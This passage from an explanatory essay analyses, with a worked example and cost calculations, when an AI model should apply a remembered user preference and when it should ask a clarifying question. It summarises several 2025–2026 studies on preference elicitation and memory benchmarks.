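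We can work out when each source would matter more. Consider only the occasions when a preference should give way. Let v be the share of them on which the message reveals this, and m the chance that the assistant applies the preference anyway. If the assistant always applies the preference when it sees no reason not to, missing information causes errors on a share 1 − v of these occasions, and unused information on a share v · m. The two are equal when

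v = 1 / (1 + m)

An assistant can wrongly apply a remembered preference because the user's message doesn't reveal that the situation is an exception, or because the message reveals it and the assistant fails to use that information. In *PairPref*, the better models missed roughly 70% of revealed exceptions when writing answers. At that rate, unused information causes more errors than missing information once messages reveal at least 59% of exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro missed 13% on BenchPreS with the selective prompt, which raises the threshold to 88%. No published study appears to have measured how often messages reveal exceptions in ordinary conversations, so we don't know which source of error is larger in everyday use.

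How much Ruth gains by mentioning her deadlines also depends on m. The earlier calculation, in which a terse message reduced the assistant's errors from 30% to 20%, assumed the best possible use of the cue. If she is in a hurry on 30% of evenings and always says so, a perfect assistant would make no errors. An assistant with m at 0.13 would give her the wrong answer on about 4% of evenings, and one with m at 0.7 would do so on 21%. These error rates would be the same if she mentioned the deadline only because the assistant had asked.

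## What asking the user can recover, and at what cost

When neither Ruth's history nor her message shows whether she is in a hurry, the assistant has four options. It can guess that she has time, as she usually does, and send the full explanation. It can offer alternatives, such as the corrected formula with the explanation underneath. It can state an assumption by saying, "I've assumed you just need this working, but I can explain what went wrong." Or it can ask, "Do you want a quick fix, or do you have time for an explanation?"

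Asking is the only way for the assistant to get the missing fact before it answers. But Ruth then has to read a question, type a reply and wait, which she will like least on evenings when she is short of time.

### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain in outcome from learning something before acting. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it for a question a as

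V(a | h) = E over o of [ max over y of E( U(y) | h, a, o ) ] − max over y of E( U(y) | h )

Here h is what the assistant knows so far, o is the user's reply, and U(y) is the utility of response y to the user. The first term is the utility the assistant can expect if it hears the reply and then chooses the best response. The second is the utility it can expect from the best response it could give now. The assistant should ask when V exceeds the cost of asking.

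V is never negative, because an assistant that has heard the reply can always ignore it. V is zero if the assistant would give the same response whatever the user said. If the reply reveals the user's state completely, V equals Δ, the loss from not seeing that state, so a question can in principle recover everything that history can't.

Suppose Ruth loses 10 points for a wrong answer and 2 for being asked a question. She replies truthfully, and her reply tells the assistant whether to explain. If she is in a hurry on 30% of evenings and her messages give no sign of it, always explaining loses her an average of 3 points per evening. Asking every time loses her 2, so the assistant should ask.

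Now bring back the cue from the earlier example. Out of 100 evenings, Ruth sends 38 terse messages, 24 of them in a hurry, and 62 longer ones, 6 of them in a hurry. An assistant that never asks and guesses from the message is wrong on 20 evenings, at an average cost of 2.0. Asking every evening also costs 2.0. But the two kinds of message call for different treatment:

- After a terse message, the best guess is that she is in a hurry. This is wrong 14 times in 38, so guessing costs 3.7 on average, and the assistant should ask.
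- After a longer message, the best guess is that she has time. This is wrong 6 times in 62, so guessing costs about 1.0, and the assistant should explain without asking.

Over 100 evenings, this policy loses 76 points for the 38 questions and 60 points for the 6 wrong answers, or 1.36 points per evening. In general, the assistant should ask when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. Here that threshold is 2/10, or 20%.

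Ruth may do better still if the assistant answers straight away in a form that is easy to correct:

| Policy | Average cost per evening |
|---|---|
| Always explain | 3.00 |
| Guess from the message | 2.00 |
| Ask every evening | 2.00 |
| Ask only after a terse message | 1.36 |
| Always send the formula with the explanation underneath | 1.00 |
| Formula with an offer to explain after a terse message, otherwise explain | 0.88 |

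The combined answer loses 1.00 because, in the earlier example, it was always one point worse than the best answer for that evening. For the last row, suppose that Ruth loses 2 points when she accepts the offer, the same as when she answers a question. She would lose them only on the 14 terse evenings when she wanted the explanation, whereas with a question she would lose 2 points on all 38.

Asking first is therefore most useful when the assistant can't hedge or easily correct a mistake, such as when it sends an email for the user.

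The calculation also assumes that a question is equally annoying every evening. If the penalty is 5 points when Ruth is in a hurry and 1 when she isn't, asking after terse messages loses 1.94 points per evening, barely less than the 2.00 lost by guessing.

Asking also helps less if the assistant doesn't act on the reply. As we saw earlier, models often keep following a remembered preference after the user mentions a reason to set it aside. Suppose the assistant asks every evening but still explains on 70% of the evenings when Ruth says she is in a hurry. Without a cue, the cost is 2.0 for the question plus 2.1 for the wrong answers, so she would be better off if the assistant explained without asking. Asking helps only if the assistant ignores fewer than a third of such replies.

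### When OpenAI wants its models to ask

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, states a similar rule in words. The assistant should weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context or trusted sources, and ask only if it is still uncertain. It should usually attempt the task and mention what information would improve the result, unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

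OpenAI gives examples of when an assistant should ask the user and when it should make an assumption. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant another one. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about the tone and any special memories, because a generic card would be little use. If someone asks who is on the Giants' roster, it should ask which team they mean or cover them all, unless its memory shows that the user supports the San Francisco Giants.

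Memory can replace the question about the Giants because the user's loyalty to a team is persistent. It would help less with the card, since a user who wanted a funny one last year may want a romantic one this year.

OpenAI classes the rule as a guideline, so context or a user's history can override it without an explicit instruction. An assistant could therefore ask less often if a user has shown that they dislike questions. The rule describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

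This wording is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries of those updates don't mention clarifying questions, but both updates included unspecified minor edits.

### Training a model to ask

Besides deciding whether to ask, the assistant has to find a useful question. In an October 2026 study mainly from MIT, M R and colleagues trained a model to find such questions for image-generation requests.

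The researchers started with very detailed photograph descriptions that people had written for an existing dataset. A language model split each description into separate details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one, such as "Is the car red?" The software then hid between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The researchers therefore knew exactly what each request left out.

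During training, the assistant, a small model (Qwen3-8B), questioned a simulated user. This was another language model that had the full description but was told to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant was allowed one question per hidden detail, then described the image it thought the user wanted. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the description it wrote.

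The assistant tried each request 32 times, and training reinforced the attempts that recovered more details than average for that request. Most attempts included the details that were easy to guess from the request, so guessing them brought little advantage, and the assistant had to learn which questions would uncover the rest.

In tests on new requests with simulated users who answered every question, the original model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it asked fewer questions and recovered fewer details.

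M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed six sessions each, or 456 in total, half with the original model and half with the trained one. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The software then generated one image.

| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
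|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the full description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

With the trained model, people got closer to the target with fewer questions and in less time, although the questions and answers were longer. The similarity scores, which have a maximum of 1, come from a model that converts text and images into lists of numbers and compares them. After adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained model's advantage was 0.034 for descriptions (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 for images (0.005 to 0.024).

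These improvements are statistically clear but hard to interpret, because nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the results. The baseline was also an untrained small model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training would help a leading commercial assistant, which may already ask better questions.

The study is still good evidence that questions can recover facts specific to one occasion. Participants saw a new, randomly chosen photograph in each session, so a record of their earlier sessions couldn't have revealed what the current session contained.

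### Users who don't know their own state

People can't always check their own state as easily as a participant could check the colour of a car by looking at the photograph again. Ruth may feel calm when she asks for an explanation, then realise halfway down the page that she doesn't have time to read it. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a stable target, while real preferences may be uncertain or changing.

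An unreliable reply is less useful, but asking may still be worthwhile. Suppose Ruth's reply correctly describes her state 90% of the time, whichever state she is in. After a terse message, the assistant would lose 2 points by asking and an average of 1 from the remaining mistakes, for a total of 3, compared with 3.7 for guessing. Asking would be worse than guessing if her replies were right less than about 83% of the time.

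The assistant can also ask about something easier to report. Ruth may misjudge how much detail she can take in, but she probably knows when her budget is due. If she can't answer even that, the assistant can give a short answer and offer more, so she can decide whether she wants it after reading the first part.

### Questions about preferences

In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could discover how a user wanted something explained. They created 100 simulated users with fixed personalities, backgrounds and levels of expertise. For each user and problem, they chose and weighted the few preferences that mattered, such as plain language, analogies or reassurance. The problems came from ten existing tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning.

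Each of 21 models answered under three conditions. It received only the problem, or it could ask the user up to five questions first, or it received the user's preferences in full. Another model judged how well each answer met the preferences. Li and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

score = 100 × (asking − problem only) / (preferences supplied − problem only)

A score of 100 means asking worked as well as having the preferences from the start, while a negative score means the model would have done better with a generic answer. Of the 210 combinations of model and test, 61 (29%) had negative scores, though a few of these were within a point of zero. The highest score was 40.

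The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to score higher. However, making the models ask a fixed number of questions helped with social reasoning but hurt with mathematics, so asking too few questions wasn't the only problem. Adapting to the user also reduced accuracy, from 65.2% when the models were given only the problem to 61.8% when they were also given the user's preferences and 60.1% when they asked questions.

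All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the results show that asking can make an answer worse. The formula for V excludes this possibility because it describes an assistant that makes the best possible use of the reply.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* by separating the choice of questions from the writing of the answer. Their system, CAPE, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. Suppose 80% of users who want detailed answers also want worked examples, compared with 20% of other users. A new user who asks for detail probably wants worked examples too, so the assistant needn't ask about them.

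CAPE represents what it has learned about a user by a hidden variable z, and updates its probabilities for z after each reply. It can then choose the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty:

information gain = H(z | replies so far) − expected H(z | replies so far and the next one)

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty we met earlier. After five questions, CAPE predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes it to a language model that writes the answer.

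On four of the PrefDisco tests, answers produced with CAPE achieved 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. When two users gave different replies to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the other model. CAPE has only about 12,000 trainable parameters and the other model has 8 billion, which suggests that information about how preferences are related matters more here than model size.

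Information gain differs from the value of information. A reply can teach the assistant a lot about Ruth without changing which answer is best tonight. If all the likely answers are equally good for her, even a very informative question isn't worth her time.

Both studies mainly test persistent features and contextual preferences. The simulated users' expertise and personality stay the same, while their preferences depend on the problem, which the model can see. Li and colleagues do describe a transient case, in which a user wants technical language when studying for a medical exam and plain language in an emergency. But each simulated user has only one set of preferences for each problem, so the tests don't include a user who wants different answers to the same problem on different days.

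A question is worth more when it is about a persistent feature, because the assistant can reuse the reply. Suppose asking Ruth a question subtracts 2 points and her reply adds 0.5 points to each answer it improves. The assistant shouldn't ask whether she is in a hurry tonight. But if it asks whether she can tell red from green, it can store her reply and use it for every later chart. By the fourth chart, the improvements will add up to the 2 points lost by asking.

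Storing replies doesn't remove the need for such questions altogether. Bose and colleagues point out that if a new task depends on something that never came up, an assistant can lack the relevant facts even about a user with a long history. But the assistant needs to fill each of these gaps only once.

### Preferences that a question creates

Asking people about their preferences may also create the preferences it seems to reveal. In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize. But when asked to price each gamble, the same people often priced the second one higher. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the way a question is asked affects the result. In 1998, Bettman, Luce and Payne made a similar argument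 about consumers' choices.

Ruth might sincerely say yes to both "Would you like to understand the mistake?" and "Shall I just fix it?" on the same evening, but each yes would lead the assistant to respond differently. The assistant could then record whichever option it happened to ask about as her preference.

This is a strong objection to relying on a single question about an unfamiliar choice. It matters less when the user has plenty of experience, and Bettman, Luce and Payne accept that people can have stable preferences about familiar things. Ruth has read dozens of explanations and knows what she gets from them. The objection also doesn't apply to a question about her deadline, because the wording of the question doesn't change when the budget is due.

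Helping someone form a preference can be useful in itself. M R and colleagues suggest that questions may encourage people to examine what they want before they accept an assistant's work. But the formula for V holds the user's utilities fixed while the assistant asks, so it can't measure whether such a question helped. A developer would have to check later whether users were still satisfied with the result.

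An assistant can reduce the problem by naming both options in the same question. It should also treat a reply as evidence about that occasion only, until the user gives a similar answer to a differently worded question.

### Learning whether a user wants to be asked

A user's history can help the assistant decide whether to ask, even though it doesn't contain tonight's answer. Some people would rather answer three questions than correct one mistake, while others find any question irritating. In the example with terse messages, if a question subtracts only 0.5 points for a user, the threshold for asking falls from 20% to 5%, so the assistant should ask even after a longer message. If a question subtracts 5 points, the threshold is 50%, and the assistant should never ask, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

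How willing a user is to be asked questions is probably a fairly lasting preference. In the small interface-design study described earlier, several preferences about being consulted settled quickly. Better evidence would require following many more people for longer.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026) tests whether an assistant can learn such preferences if they do last. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has four simulated users, each based on a character from *The Big Bang Theory* or the American version of *The Office*, with names and other identifying details changed. Each user has settings for 14 aspects of how the assistant should behave, such as how it asks for missing information and whether it acts without approval. These settings can differ between work and personal life.

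Each user has 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. In most of them, the user reacts to what the assistant does, for example by complaining about a reminder they didn't ask for, but never names the preferred setting. Five of the sessions contain an event that changes one of the user's preferences, and the other preferences stay fixed. The benchmark therefore can't show that willingness to be asked lasts, because its design assumes this.

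After the last session, the assistant faces new tasks in which it must choose a setting. The researchers tested four memory systems with each of four language models. The table shows averages over the models:

| Memory system | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in personal life, where the two differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
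| Simple search of past messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes in a file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Choosing at random would give the correct setting 45.2% of the time. The three systems that search for relevant memories were therefore barely better than chance and no better than having no memory. Only the file of notes, which the model reads in full, was clearly better.

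The search systems often returned the wrong kind of information. In a sample of tests, they gave the model an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In one case, all four systems had stored a user's objection to an unrequested reminder, but only the file gave it to the model. The others returned notes about the content of earlier tasks.

For example, if Ruth asks about a formula, a search for similar conversations will find notes about spreadsheets. It could miss her complaint about too many questions, which she might have made while planning a holiday. The assistant could avoid this problem by always reading a short list of how she likes to be consulted.

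The file had its own weakness in that models sometimes applied a preference too broadly. When a user wanted different things at work and in personal life, the model used the setting from one in the other in about 27% of cases. For example, one user asked the assistant in a personal session to handle one task at a time. This appeared in the file as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work, where the user wanted something else.

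An assistant that knows the user's preference may still not ask for information it needs. Models that were told the correct setting selected it at least 96% of the time. But when a setting required them to gather missing information from the user, they often asked too little and acted on their own assumptions.
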